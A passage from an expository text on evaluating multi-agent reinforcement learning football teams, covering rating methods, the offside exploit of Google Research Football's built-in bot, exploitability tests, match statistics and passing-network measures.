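The extended rating was tested on eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings, giving the first version only a 41% chance against the second. The extended rating predicted the right favourite in all three and gave the first version a 72% chance against the second. It is useful for prediction, but adding copies of a player can still distort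 it, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes.

α-Rank, introduced in 2019, replaces the equilibrium with a process that moves from team to team. As Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, describe it, a team's rating is the long-run proportion of time that the process spends on it. In a simplified version, the process moves from any team to each team that tends to beat it, always at the same rate. It would then spend a third of its time on each of A, B and C, however wide the margins between them. If the evaluator added a copy of C, the process would have two ways to leave A, and the proportions would become 20% for A, 40% for B and 40% for the two copies of C together. This simple version therefore rewards B for the extra copy, much as Elo would.

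Another approach uses voting theory. It treats each task or opponent as a voter that ranks the teams by how well they do against it, then combines the rankings with a voting rule. Some voting rules are unaffected by duplicate teams. But as Marris and colleagues point out, a ranking does not record the size of a lead, so a narrow advantage counts as much as an overwhelming one.

Marris and colleagues' deviation ratings extend Nash averaging to games with more than two players and to games where one player's gain need not be another's loss. They use a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over all players' joint choices under which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single choice. A strategy's rating is the expected change in payoff from switching to it, and the method selects the equilibrium that makes these changes as low as possible. For two opposing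 teams, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the ratings match those from Nash averaging apart from a constant, so they change nothing for an evaluator with an ordinary table of football results.

They could be more useful for comparing teams across a set of prepared match situations. Marris and colleagues took a similar approach to language models from 2024, using a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses one of 18 tasks. The third player's payoff is larger when the task separates the two models clearly. Four models tied for first place, and breaking the ratings down by task showed where each was strong. One did well at generating code, for example, and another at summarising. With football situations in place of the tasks, such a breakdown might suggest where two strong teams differ, though it would still be based on their results rather than on what their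 players did.

### Teams with identical results

No rating method that uses only the payoff matrix can separate two teams with identical entries in it. Suppose teams X and Y have the same expected score against every other team in the pool, and score 0.5 against each other. Swapping X and Y then leaves the matrix unchanged, so any rule that uses only the matrix, and doesn't depend on the order in which the teams are listed, must give both teams the same rating. Average scores, fitted Elo ratings, Nash averaging and deviation ratings all have this limit. Replacing the expected scores with goal differences does not help if X and Y have the same goal differences too.

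Teams like this can play very differently. For example, a team that always attacks down the left has a mirror image that always attacks down the right. On a symmetrical pitch, against opponents that defend both sides equally well, the two teams have the same chance of winning. By the same symmetry, each scores 0.5 against the other. No rating based on these results can separate them, but anyone who recorded where they attack could quickly tell them apart.

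Someone who only has to choose a team for a tournament against the same opponents can reasonably ignore the difference between two teams that do equally well against all of them. But the tie depends on which opponents the evaluator happened to include. Adding a single opponent with a weak left-back would break it, because the team that attacks down the right would do better against that opponent. To think of adding one, the evaluator would already have to suspect that the two teams prefer different sides.

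The measured results of two teams are rarely identical, and small differences in their ratings may be due to chance. The problem is worst when the pool contains a single opponent, as when an evaluator tests Google Research Football teams only against the built-in bot. Each team then has only one result, and any two teams with the same win rate against the bot get the same rating.

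## How one offside tactic beat the built-in bot in Google Research Football

A team that usually beats the built-in bot may have found only one weakness in it. In 2023 Song and colleagues trained eleven-a-side teams from scratch against the bot at its highest difficulty, running each configuration with four random seeds. On their largest system, the teams reached an 80% win rate after an average of 4.9 hours. Replays showed that every team had learned the same tactic, which relied on the bot's poor handling of the offside rule.

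### How the charging tactic works

Players are offside if they are in the opponents' half and closer to the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. If a teammate passes to them there, the other side gets a free kick. The last opponent is usually the goalkeeper, so the rearmost defender normally sets the offside line.

When the bot had the ball, all the trained team's outfield players ran forward into the bot's half. Any bot player still near the trained team's goal had only the goalkeeper ahead, and was offside unless the ball was even closer to that goal. The bot did not always account for this and passed anyway, which gave the trained team a free kick. The trained team played the free kick to a teammate, who ran to the penalty area and shot. The bot also defended badly against these runs.

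The tactic leaves half the pitch empty. An opponent could dribble through the line of charging players, or pass to a teammate who starts running from their own half, where nobody can be offside. Either move would leave only the goalkeeper to beat.

The training experiments also suggest that beating the bot required little defending. One configuration failed to learn when goals scored and conceded had equal weight, but reached a high win rate when Song and colleagues removed the penalty for conceding. Adding offside and match information to the players' observations slowed learning. The researchers thought this information mattered little against the bot, though they later used it to help teams avoid offside traps set by stronger opponents.

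The same weakness had already appeared in five-a-side matches. Shang, Espeholt and colleagues (2021) reported in *Agent-Centric Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that trained teams won the ball by luring the bot offside "instead of actual defending". Song, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared seven training algorithms in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*. Two never won a full match, but the other five won 95% to 99% of five-a-side matches and all learned similar strategies. Their defenders moved up together to force offsides, and in attack one player went for goal while teammates drew defenders away. Teams trained with different algorithms in different laboratories have therefore learned the offside tactic.

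### How bot-trained teams did against other opponents

Kurach and colleagues had shown the danger of relying on a fixed opponent when they introduced the simulator in 2019. They trained a policy, A, against the medium bot, and it won by an average of 4.25 goals. They then froze A and trained another policy, B, against it. B beat A by an average of 11.93 goals, but its average goal difference against the bot was −0.27.

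Shang and colleagues tested their teams in a public league, where each played 300 matches against other participants' entries. Their bot-trained team dominated the bot in direct matches but finished with an Elo rating of 1,048, compared with 1,000 for the bot itself. A 48-point lead corresponds to an expected score of only 0.57. Their best team trained against a self-play opponent was rated 1,992. It also had a different network and nine times as much training, so the choice of opponent may not explain the whole gap.

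Scores against the bot also gave a misleading comparison of network designs. Shang and colleagues tested a plain network and one with an attention module, which let players use information from their teammates' networks. The plain network scored more against the bot, which the researchers attributed to it exploiting the offside weakness better. Against the self-play opponent, which was harder to beat, only teams with the attention module learned to win.

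### Why training kept returning to the tactic

Song and colleagues tried to move beyond charging by training new teams against a growing population of opponents that included the bot from the start. Each generation started from the previous generation's network and trained until it won more than 90% of matches or reached a time limit. The reward combined goals and assists with smaller terms for keeping the ball and staying close to opponents, which the researchers hoped would encourage defending.

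It did not produce a lasting change. In a replay of two policies from this run, each team stood around the other's penalty area and neither defended. A new generation could beat the older ones by shooting or dribbling slightly better, without a new style of play.

The sixteenth generation, main_16, did start to defend. In its replay, two players stayed back, but the team lost to the bot. The seventeenth, main_17, trained against opponents that included both the bot and earlier policies. After training, it had given up defending and beat the bot again by leaving it offside.

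Here is how this can happen, using invented numbers. Suppose a charging team has an expected score of 0.85 against the bot and 0.50 against older charging teams. A team that has only just begun to defend scores 0.40 against the bot, which attacks well, but 0.70 against the older teams.

| Opponents in training | Charging team | Team beginning to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Half bot, half older teams | 0.675 | 0.55 |
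| Older teams only | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With these numbers, charging is the better tactic whenever the bot makes up more than about 31% of the opposition. A team with a well-trained defence might beat every opponent, but training improves a policy in small steps, and the first steps towards defending would lower its score. Charging is then a local optimum, where small changes make the team worse even if a larger change would make it better.

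Song and colleagues therefore removed the bot from the pool and added the highest-rated policies from other runs. Without the bot, training no longer rewarded policies for returning to the offside trick. They also found that the choice of opponent could encourage a particular style. One team, rewarded only for goals, learned to pass well by playing against a team that pressed hard.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the bot, because the researchers also changed the starting policies and selected opponents by hand. Keeping the bot doesn't always trap a population, either. Song and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a five-a-side run that began with only the bot in the pool. The second generation beat the first but lost to the bot, completing a cycle, yet by the eleventh generation the newest policy beat every other member of the population, including the bot. That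 team defended as a group, which the paper's 2023 preprint attributes to an extra reward for staying close to the ball. Both team size and reward differed from the failed run, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

### The phalanx

An offside tactic can also develop without the bot. One group of developers used self-play to train a single network to control both eleven-player teams. The players learned to run towards the opponents' end to leave the opponents offside. In the extreme case, which the developers called the "phalanx", the two teams crowded opposite ends of the pitch, so almost any pass led to an offside.

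Players then became reluctant to touch the ball, since winning it back often led to another offside. Sometimes they let the ball go when they could have taken it and scored. The developers suggested that this was because the network received only the last four frames, so a few frames after a pass it had no record of whether a player had been offside when the pass was made. They expected more training and a better algorithm to produce more refined play.

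The phalanx shows why self-play results alone are not enough to judge a team. Both teams used the same network, so each had an expected score of 0.5 whether they played well or stood at opposite ends avoiding the ball. Longer training may not fix every offside problem. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* used an automated search for weaknesses and found that TiZero, a much stronger self-play team, still frequently passed to players who were clearly offside.

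### What the case proves

The charging teams show that a team can have a high win rate against one opponent while playing in a way that other opponents could easily exploit. Showing that two teams with the same win rate can play differently would require two teams with matched results and a measured difference in how they play. The contrast between main_16 and main_17 does not show this, because one lost to the bot and the other beat it. The teams that did well against the bot in the original experiments played alike.

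If the only aim is to beat the bot, there is arguably nothing wrong with charging. Offside traps are within the rules, human teams use them, and the reward was for goals, not attractive football. In other games, researchers deliberately train agents to exploit weak opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that uses earlier hands to win more from weak players, while recognising strong players and adjusting to them. It also exploited some types of opponent it had not met in training.

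The reply is right for a competition in which the bot is the only opponent, but it does not justify calling the charging team good at football or using it as evidence that the players have learned to defend. The poker agent adapts to its opponent, whereas the policies in the failed population run charged at each other as well as at the bot.

A team meant to play well in general needs tests against weak and unusual opponents as well as strong ones. In the fighting game used in *FootsiesGym* (2026), trained policies became more skilled but also more reactive, and they failed to keep a high win rate against an opponent that stood still.

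### Checking a high score

The first check is to play the team against opponents it did not meet in training. Song and colleagues point out that the bot keeps much the same strategy at every difficulty level, so raising its difficulty is a poor substitute. Papers still rely on the bot for full matches. For example, *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports eleven-a-side tests against it at several difficulty levels.

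More varied opponents are available. For their 2026 tests of short attacking scenarios, Rafieioskouei and colleagues reserved independently trained teams with different defensive tactics, including pressing and defending near their own goal. Evaluators can also submit a team to the public ranking described by Song and colleagues (2024) to face opponents built by other people. That ranking had collected 486 eleven-a-side entries and 23,562 matches.

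Even new opponents may share a weakness. In the preprint by Song and colleagues, the game's built-in rules controlled every goalkeeper. The preprint reports that one of their five-a-side teams learned to send a long ball towards goal while a teammate distracted the goalkeeper. Matches against other teams with the same goalkeeper would not show whether this trick worked against a better goalkeeper.

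The second check is to train an exploiter. The evaluator freezes the team's policy π, trains a new policy to beat it, and records the new policy's win rate. The team's true exploitability can be defined as

e(π) = max over β of P(β beats π),

where β ranges over all possible opposing policies. *VGC-Bench* (2025) uses this kind of test for teams in competitive Pokémon, taking the highest win rate that the exploiter reaches during a long training run. The exploiter starts from a policy trained by imitation, since a random one may win too rarely to learn from.

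If an exploiter wins 70% of its matches, e(π) is at least about 0.7, allowing for sampling error. A 20% win rate does not prove that the team is safe, because a better exploiter might exist. *FootsiesGym* gives the same warning about its own measurements. An evaluator comparing two teams should therefore train the exploiters for equal time and repeat the training from several random starts.

Most teams will probably have a weakness that an exploiter can find. In the fighting-game experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained in the single-player game was easier to exploit than almost all the selected policies from two-player training, but the two-player methods also struggled to produce policies that were hard to exploit. Song and colleagues found that exploiters kept beating the newest version of their main football team, which then had to learn to beat them. Late in training,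 each new main team or exploiter took one to two days to reach an 80% win rate, so the time an exploiter needs is worth reporting along with its final score. Training one exploiter with rewards for attacking and another with rewards for defending also helps, because they test the team's defence and attack respectively.

The third check is to watch replays, which is how Song and colleagues discovered the charging tactic. They built a viewer that shows each player's position, direction and speed from above and lets the user step through the match. When a team beats the bot, the evaluator should check where the team's defenders stand while the bot has the ball and how the team wins it back. If most of the bot's attacks end with an offside while the defenders are in the bot's half, the win rate is a poor measure of whether the team can defend. When an exploiter beats a team, replays can also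 show which weakness it found.

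## Counting passes, possession and positions

Viewers could spot the charging tactic in replays because it was conspicuous and every team used it. Smaller differences, such as whether a team averages 15 or 17 passes a match, are harder to see by watching ten matches. A simulator can log the position of the ball and every player at each step, so a program can count passes over thousands of matches. These counts are behavioural statistics, which describe what the players did, not who won. However, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a pass, and that decision can change which team appears to pass more.

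### Turning a match log into events

Song and colleagues built their event detector for Google Research Football around changes of ball ownership. For each change, it records the players involved, such as the passer and the receiver, so an evaluator can find every assist or bad pass and attribute it to a player.

A simple detector goes through the log in order and compares each player who gains the ball with the last player who had it, skipping the steps when nobody has it. It records a pass and its length if the two are teammates, and a loss of the ball if they are opponents. If play stopped in between, such as for a foul, it records neither. In Google Research Football, passing, shooting and sliding are separate actions, so the action log helps show how a team lost the ball.

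| Event | Working definition | A choice that changes the count |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The ball goes from one player to a teammate, with no opponent gaining it in between | The minimum length |
| Interception | An opponent gains the ball after a player has kicked it | Whether to include shots and clearances as well as attempted passes |
| Tackle | An opponent takes the ball from a player who is still dribbling | Whether to count failed attempts |
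| Shot | A player chooses the shooting action or kicks the ball towards goal | Whether to count blocked shots |

The minimum length for counting a pass can change which team appears to pass more. Suppose one team completes passes of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 12 metres, while another completes passes of 8, 11, 14 and 18 metres. With no minimum, the first team leads by seven passes to four. With a minimum of 5 metres, the second team leads by four to two. The right minimum depends on the size of the pitch. Ten metres is a short pass in human football, but it is more than 40% of the length of the 24-metre pitch on which Liu and colleagues tested their 2019 MuJoCo teams.

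MuJoCo players have no passing action, so the log records who touched the ball but not what the player intended. In 2019 Liu and colleagues counted two consecutive kicks as a pass if the players were teammates and as an interception if they were opponents. A miskick that reaches a teammate therefore counts as a pass.

A pass count is easier to interpret when we know how many passes would occur by chance. Suppose each of the other players were equally likely to kick the ball next. In a two-a-side match, one of the three other players is a teammate, so interceptions would be twice as common as passes. In an eleven-a-side match, ten of the other 21 are teammates, so passes and interceptions would be almost equally common.

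### Two meanings of possession

Liu and colleagues measured possession in two ways in their 2021 humanoid study. In the first, a team has possession if one of its players touched the ball last. The second, which they call ball control, is the proportion of time when the player nearest the ball belongs to the team.

Possession and ball control differ most for a team that kicks the ball long. Suppose a defender clears the ball towards an opponent, who takes three seconds to reach it. The defender's team has possession for all three seconds because it touched the ball last, but the other team has ball control as soon as its player is nearest to the ball. A team that often clears the ball could therefore have high possession and low ball control.

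Pass frequency also depends on how it is defined. The humanoid study defines it as the share of touches that are passes of at least 5 metres, so a player who dribbles with many small touches lowers the figure without passing less. Liu and colleagues note that a single kick typically involves contact over two or three consecutive steps. Counting each of those steps as a touch would give a much lower pass frequency than counting them together as one.

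### Measuring where the players are

In both studies, Liu and colleagues measured a two-player team's spread as the percentage of time that the teammates were at least 5 metres apart. With this cut-off, two players who always stay 4.9 metres apart score 0%, but they would score 100% if they always stayed 5.1 metres apart. The average distance between teammates avoids this jump and also works for larger teams.

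A team's centroid is the average position of its players. In a weighted centroid, some players count for more than others:

c = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where xᵢ is the position of player i and wᵢ is that player's weight. An evaluator might give more weight to players near the ball, or give the goalkeeper a weight of zero. Suppose the ten outfield players are on average 50 metres from their own goal line and the goalkeeper is 5 metres from it. The centroid is at 50 metres without the goalkeeper and at about 46 metres with equal weights.

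Convex-hull area is the area inside an imaginary elastic band stretched around the players. Including the goalkeeper changes this measure far more. If the outfield players fill a rectangle 40 metres wide and 30 metres deep, the area is 1,200 square metres. A goalkeeper 30 metres behind the middle of the back line adds a triangle of 600 square metres, which makes the team look 50% more spread out. The error would be especially misleading for a charging team, which leaves its goalkeeper far behind. (The measure is useless for two-player teams, because a band around two points encloses no area.)

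The distance from a player to the nearest opponent shows how much room that player has. Its average for the player on the ball measures pressure from the other team, while its average for that player's teammates measures how open they are to receive a pass. Averaging over the whole team mixes the two, so a closely marked dribbler with ten free teammates could appear to be under no pressure.

The humanoid study also measured territory, the share of the pitch that is closer to one of the team's players than to any opponent. Territory depends on both teams, since a team can gain it without moving if its opponents bunch together.

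All these averages can hide a pattern. A team that stays near the halfway line can have the same average centroid as one that moves between the two penalty areas. Separate averages for play with and without the ball would usually reveal the difference.

### Passing and ball chasing in two-a-side matches

In the 2019 study, the total numbers of passes and interceptions stayed flat throughout training. From these totals alone, the teams would seem never to have learned to pass. But Liu and colleagues also counted passes and interceptions of more than 10 metres. Long interceptions stayed flat, while long passes became much more common and eventually matched them. If luck alone decided who kicked the ball next, long passes would have been half as common as long interceptions.

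Since the total number of passes stayed flat while long passes increased, short passes must have become rarer. Many of the early short passes may have been accidents, with two teammates crowding around the ball and kicking it in turn. The position measures fit this explanation. Early in training, the players' average speed towards the ball rose quickly and teammates spent less time apart. Later they ran less directly at the ball and spread out again. Liu and colleagues also saw repeated crosses from the sideline to a teammate in the centre, who often changed direction in time to receive the ball.

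Less ball chasing and more spread may not be signs of teamwork. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2021) used the same game and measures as the 2019 study but found a different pattern. Its players trained first alone, then one against one, then two against two. In the second and third stages, their opponents were fixed players from the stage before. Training took fewer than 40 million steps of play, compared with tens of billions in the 2019 study.

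In the two-a-side stage, speed towards the ball rose, dropped sharply and then climbed steadily for the rest of training. Samtani and colleagues also compared training players to choose an action every 0.05 seconds with training them to choose one every 0.1 seconds. The longer interval gave a success rate about 10% higher. Players trained with it ran faster towards the ball and passed more, both overall and over long distances, but they were not more spread out.

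One finding did agree with the 2019 study. Long interceptions were more common than long passes at first, but the passes later caught up.

Differences in the rewards may partly explain why the results for ball chasing differ. In 2019, population-based training reduced the weight of the reward for running towards the ball, whereas Samtani and colleagues kept a fixed reward for getting closer to it. They also chose opponents partly for their speed towards the ball. These opponents had learned to play alone and so could not coordinate, which might have given a team facing them less need to spread out.

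High speed towards the ball is weak evidence against teamwork, because a player running to meet a teammate's pass moves towards the ball just as a ball chaser does. Reporting this speed separately for moments after a teammate's kick and moments when the ball is loose would be more useful.

### Passing and Elo in the humanoid game

The 2021 humanoid teams learned to control the ball before they learned to pass it far. Liu and colleagues saved the players at 16 points in training and tested each saved version against the same 13 teams. During the first 24 hours, the players crowded around the ball, and possession rose quickly as they learned to run and to get up after falling. After that, passes became more frequent and longer. After a day of training, fewer than 20% of passes travelled more than 10 metres. By the end, about 40% did, and 6% of touches were passes. Possession kept improving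 for at least a week, and the number of long passes kept rising for at least two weeks.

Elo rose over the same period, and Liu and colleagues report that performance was positively correlated with coordination and team tactics. This does not prove that passing made the teams win, because the players were also learning to run faster, stay upright and intercept the ball, and anything that improves during training will tend to rise with Elo. A better test would compare teams that move similarly well but pass different amounts.

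Liu and colleagues also used a measure from the analysis of human football called off-ball scoring opportunity. For each point on the pitch, it multiplies three estimated probabilities: that the ball will go there, that the receiving player will control it, and that a shot from there will score. The scoring probability depends on the distance to goal. In the main results, they averaged the value at the receiver's position over passes of at least 15 metres. This average rose during training, although no reward directly encouraged it. When they included passes as short as 5 metres, they also found more passes with high values.

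The measure is more informative than a pass count because a pass to a well-placed striker gets a higher value than a pass from one defender to another. But Liu and colleagues estimated the probabilities separately for each stage of training, using the players' own matches. If players became better at shooting, the same position would receive a higher value, so part of the rise could come from better shooting rather than better positions. Using one set of probabilities for every stage would remove this effect, though they might suit some stages poorly.

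These figures come from 300 matches at each stage, played by the three players with the highest Elo in a population. These players may pass more than the rest of the population. The published error margins cover differences between matches but not between training runs.

### TiZero and six other systems

*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared the passing of its eleven-a-side Google Research Football team with that of six other systems. WeKick won a 2020 competition in which each entry controlled one player at a time and built-in rules moved the others. TiKick learned from recordings of WeKick but controlled all the outfield players. JiDi_3rd came third in a 2022 competition. Two others were hand-written competition entries, and the sixth was the built-in bot on its hard setting. The assists per goal below are average assists divided by average goals.

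| System | Passes per match | Pass success | Assists | Goals | Assists per goal | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero | 19.2 | 73% | 1.30 | 3.42 | 0.38 | 85.0% |
| TiKick | 6.99 | 65% | 0.61 | 1.79 | 0.34 | 54.3% |
| JiDi_3rd | 3.96 | 44% | 0.35 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 43.0% |
| WeKick | 5.33 | 53% | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 26.8% |
| Hand-written team 1 | 7.28 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 23.1% |
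| Hand-written team 2 | 7.50 | 63% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 22.7% |
| Built-in bot | 11.5 | 66% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 15.6% |

Lin and colleagues wanted to know whether TiZero won through teamwork or through one player's skill. They concluded that it cooperated more than the other systems, since it led them in passes, pass success and assists. The assists are weaker evidence than the passes because TiZero also scored far more goals. A teammate assisted about 38% of its goals, the same proportion as for the built-in bot and one of the hand-written teams.

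The table also does not support a general rule that teams that pass more win more. The built-in bot passed more than any system except TiZero and had the lowest win rate. The correlation between passes and win rate is 0.61 across all seven systems but −0.56 without TiZero, so the positive correlation depends on one team. Six or seven systems are too few to establish a correlation in either direction.

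TiZero's training also rewarded some of the behaviour that Lin and colleagues measured. A goal earned 1, a successful pass before a goal earned 0.05, and each step with the ball earned 0.0001. Players lost 0.001 for bunching too closely. If that penalty applied at every step, bunching for 1,000 of a match's 3,000 steps would lose as much reward as conceding a goal. So although TiZero does pass, its passing is not evidence that a reward for goals alone would produce passing.

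### Making the counts comparable

Two teams' statistics are comparable only if the teams faced the same opponents. A team may complete more passes because its opponents stand back instead of pressing. When opponents improve during training, they may also intercept more passes, so the number of completed passes can stay flat even if the team passes better. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in the humanoid study by using fixed opponents.

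Differences in match length can also make pass counts misleading. Suppose one team in the 2019 MuJoCo game makes four passes a minute but usually ends the match with a goal after 15 seconds. It averages about one pass per match. A team that makes two passes a minute and always plays the full 45 seconds averages 1.5, so it has the higher count per match even though it passes half as often.

Even a count per minute can mislead if one team has the ball much more than the other. A team that rarely loses the ball gives its opponents few passes to intercept, so interceptions should be divided by the passes the opponents attempt. If one team intercepts 12 of 60 passes and another intercepts 18 of 120, the second has more interceptions but the first intercepts a larger share, 20% against 15%.

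The score can affect the figures too. In Google Research Football, the side that concedes a goal kicks off, so each goal a team scores gives its opponents possession. Policies that can observe the score may also play differently when they are ahead. Counting only play while the scores are level reduces both effects, but leaves little to measure when one team nearly always takes an early lead.

The three statistics in Wang and colleagues' 2025 M3HF study need similar adjustments. The number of interceptions depends on how often the opponents had the ball, and the number of good shots depends on how the evaluator defines "good". Total movement depends on match length. Also reporting how spread out the players were and how far they were from the nearest opponent would help to distinguish running into space from chasing the ball. The human comments that shaped the rewards could also have asked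 for more running. If they did, extra movement would show that the players followed the advice but not that they coordinated.

### When a statistic becomes a reward

Even if good teams pass often, a small bonus for each pass during training can outweigh the reward for goals. With a bonus of 0.05 per completed pass, two defenders who passed to each other every ten steps would collect 15 points in a 3,000-step match, as much as the team would get for scoring 15 goals.

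TiZero's reward gave a bonus only for passes that came before a goal, which removes the incentive to pass back and forth all match. It could still encourage an unnecessary pass near goal if every pass in the move earned the bonus. Suppose a striker has a 60% chance of scoring, and a sideways pass would reduce the team's chance to 58%. If a goal is worth 1 and the bonus is 0.05, passing has the higher expected reward (0.58 × 1.05 = 0.609, compared with 0.60 for shooting) even though it makes a goal less likely.

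Penalising players for losing the ball can have the opposite effect. Suppose a forward pass succeeds 70% of the time and a completed pass leads to a goal 10% of the time, which gives a 7% chance of a goal. Continuing to dribble leads to a goal 5% of the time, and the player loses the ball only 10% of the time. Without a penalty, the pass is better. With a penalty of c for losing the ball, the expected rewards are

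- 0.07 − 0.3c for the pass
- 0.05 − 0.1c for dribbling.

Dribbling becomes the better choice once the penalty c is greater than 0.1 goals. A smaller penalty may do no harm. In Song and colleagues' population run that failed to move beyond charging, the reward weights were 0.05 for losing the ball and 5 for a team goal. Losing the ball therefore counted for a hundredth of a goal, too little to discourage the pass in this example.

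The humanoid study provides experimental evidence that rewarding teamwork can make teams perform worse. Liu and colleagues trained some populations with two extra rewards, one for kicking the ball towards a teammate and one for controlling more territory. These teams performed well but generally worse than teams without the extra rewards. Their speed and ball control were similar, but the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30% lower. The players may have given up some attacking play to collect the new rewards. Liu and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that a population of only 16 was too small to tune so many reward weights. They added both rewards at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

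A reward can affect a statistic that it does not directly target. In the 2019 game, both teammates could earn a reward for running towards the ball, but in the humanoid game only the nearer one could. This gave the farther player one less reason to chase the ball, so the later fall in crowding was not due only to competition. An evaluator should check whether the training reward encouraged a statistic before treating it as evidence of teamwork, and should keep at least one measure of teamwork out of training.

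## Passing networks

A passing network records who passes to whom. Each player is a node, and the arrow from one player to another is labelled with the number of passes in that direction. The network can therefore distinguish teams with the same pass count, such as two teams that each complete 60 passes, one by sending the ball through the same midfielder every time and the other by sharing it evenly.

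In *A network theory analysis of football strategies*, López Peña and Touchette (2012) built networks like this for teams at the 2010 World Cup. They wanted to measure the style that experts recognise in famous teams. Nine years later, other researchers applied the same measures to learned teams in Google Research Football.

### From a list of passes to a network

The evaluator starts with a list of completed passes and counts the passes A_ij from each player i to each teammate j. An eleven-player team has 110 of these counts, one for each ordered pair of players, so filling them takes many passes. Spain averaged 417 passes a match at the 2010 World Cup, almost four per pair. TiZero averaged 19.2, or about one for every six pairs, and would need 27 matches to reach 500 passes.

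The next step turns the counts into distances. The arrow from i to j has length 1/A_ij, so players who often pass to each other are close together, wherever they stand on the pitch. If i never passes to j, the length is infinite. The distance d_ij is the length of the shortest route from i to j, which may go through other players. For example, if i passes to j twice, the direct route has length 0.5. If i also passes to k ten times and k passes to j ten times, the route through k has length 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is shorter.

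Closeness measures how short a player's routes to and from teammates are. In a team of n players it is

C_i = 2(n − 1) / (Σ_j d_ij + Σ_j d_ji).

Betweenness measures how much the routes between other players depend on player i:

B_i = Σ_jk n_jk(i) / g_jk.

Here g_jk is the number of shortest routes from j to k, n_jk(i) is the number of those that go through i, and the sum covers every ordered pair of i's teammates. López Peña and Touchette also divide by 90, the number of such pairs in a full team, to get a percentage.

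PageRank, which comes from web search, gives players a high score if they receive passes from teammates who themselves have high scores:

x_i = p Σ_j (A_ji / L_j) x_j + q.

L_j is the total number of passes player j makes. López Peña and Touchette set p, the probability that a player passes instead of keeping the ball and shooting, to 0.85, and q, a small base score that every player gets, to 1. The result is roughly the probability that a player will have the ball after several passes.

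### A four-player example

Suppose four players complete 60 passes. In the first pattern, one player, the hub, makes ten passes to each teammate and receives ten from each, and the teammates never pass to each other. The three teammates form six ordered pairs, and the only route between the players in each pair goes through the hub. The hub's betweenness is therefore 6, everyone else's is 0, and the standard deviation across the four players is about 2.6.

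In the second pattern, each player passes five times to each teammate. The direct route is always the shortest, so every player's betweenness is 0. In the third, the players pass the ball around a circle in one direction, with 15 passes along each of the four arrows.

| Pattern | Betweenness | Standard deviation of betweenness | Closeness | Share of total PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything through a hub | Hub 6, others 0 | 2.6 | Hub 10, others 6 | Hub 48%, others 17% |
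| Everyone to everyone | 0 each | 0 | 5 each | 25% each |
| One-way circle | 3 each | 0 | 7.5 each | 25% each |

A large standard deviation in betweenness means that the team depends on a few players. If every pass goes to or from one hub, an opponent can stop all the passing by marking that player. But a standard deviation of 0 does not guarantee a robust team. Players who pass in a circle all have the same betweenness, yet marking any one of them breaks the circle. The mean distinguishes the circle from a team in which everyone passes to everyone, because the betweenness scores add up to the total number of intermediaries on all the shortest routes. The average shortest route has one intermediary in the circle and none when everyone passes to everyone.

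Closeness is harder to interpret. Every player in the hub team has a higher closeness than the players in the evenly connected team, because the same 60 passes are concentrated on fewer arrows. Closeness also doubles if a team makes twice as many passes in the same pattern, whereas betweenness and PageRank stay the same.

Two players from the 2010 World Cup show how PageRank and betweenness can differ. Xavi had the highest PageRank in the Spanish team, 14.7% of the total, but his betweenness was only 1.2%. Germany's Schweinsteiger had a PageRank of 17.3% and a betweenness of 13.2%. Both often received the ball, but Xavi's teammates had other short passing routes to one another, while many of the shortest German routes went through Schweinsteiger.

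### Passing and skill in 15 trained agents

Scott, Fujii and Onishi (2021) asked in *How does AI play football?* whether passing networks change as learned teams get better. They trained agents in Google Research Football for 100 million steps each against the easy and medium built-in bots, and for 200 million against the hard one. In each of the three setups they saved the policy at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of training, which gave them 15 agents.

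Every agent played every other agent 50 times, for a total of 5,250 matches. Scott and colleagues rated the agents with TrueSkill, and the ratings ran from 7.0 to 34.1. The three lowest-rated agents were the ones saved after 20% of training.

The three highest-rated agents had all trained against the easy bot. Scott and colleagues found this counterintuitive and suggested that better training strategies might exist. An agent that often scores against a weak opponent may get more rewards to learn from. By the end of training, the agent trained against the easy bot was beating it by an average of 8.20 goals, while the agent trained against the hard bot was winning by an average of 2.81. But each of the three setups was run only once, so the difference between them could also be due to chance.

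For each agent, Scott and colleagues calculated 16 statistics and correlated them with its TrueSkill rating. Four were simple counts or percentages:

- total shots, r = 0.77 (p = 0.001)
- percentage of successful shots, r = 0.68 (p = 0.005)
- percentage of successful passes, r = 0.62 (p = 0.014)
- total attempted passes, r = −0.50 (p = 0.061).

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the statistic and the rating were unrelated. The result for total passes is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and it does not support the idea that better agents passed more.

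The other 12 statistics summarised the three network measures across each team's players. The table gives the correlations, with p-values in brackets.

| Measure | Team mean | Standard deviation | Highest player | Lowest player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | −0.64 (0.010) | −0.54 (0.036) | −0.61 (0.015) | −0.66 (0.007) |
| Betweenness | 0.72 (0.002) | 0.65 (0.009) | 0.65 (0.009) | 0.0 (0.0) |
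| PageRank | −0.05 (0.848) | 0.58 (0.022) | 0.48 (0.068) | −0.91 (0.001) |

The strongest result is the correlation of −0.91 with the lowest PageRank in the team. Scott and colleagues think the player with the lowest PageRank was probably the goalkeeper, and that the agents learned to keep the ball away from him. They take the greater variation in betweenness as a sign that better agents had a more balanced passing strategy.

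### How far to trust the correlations

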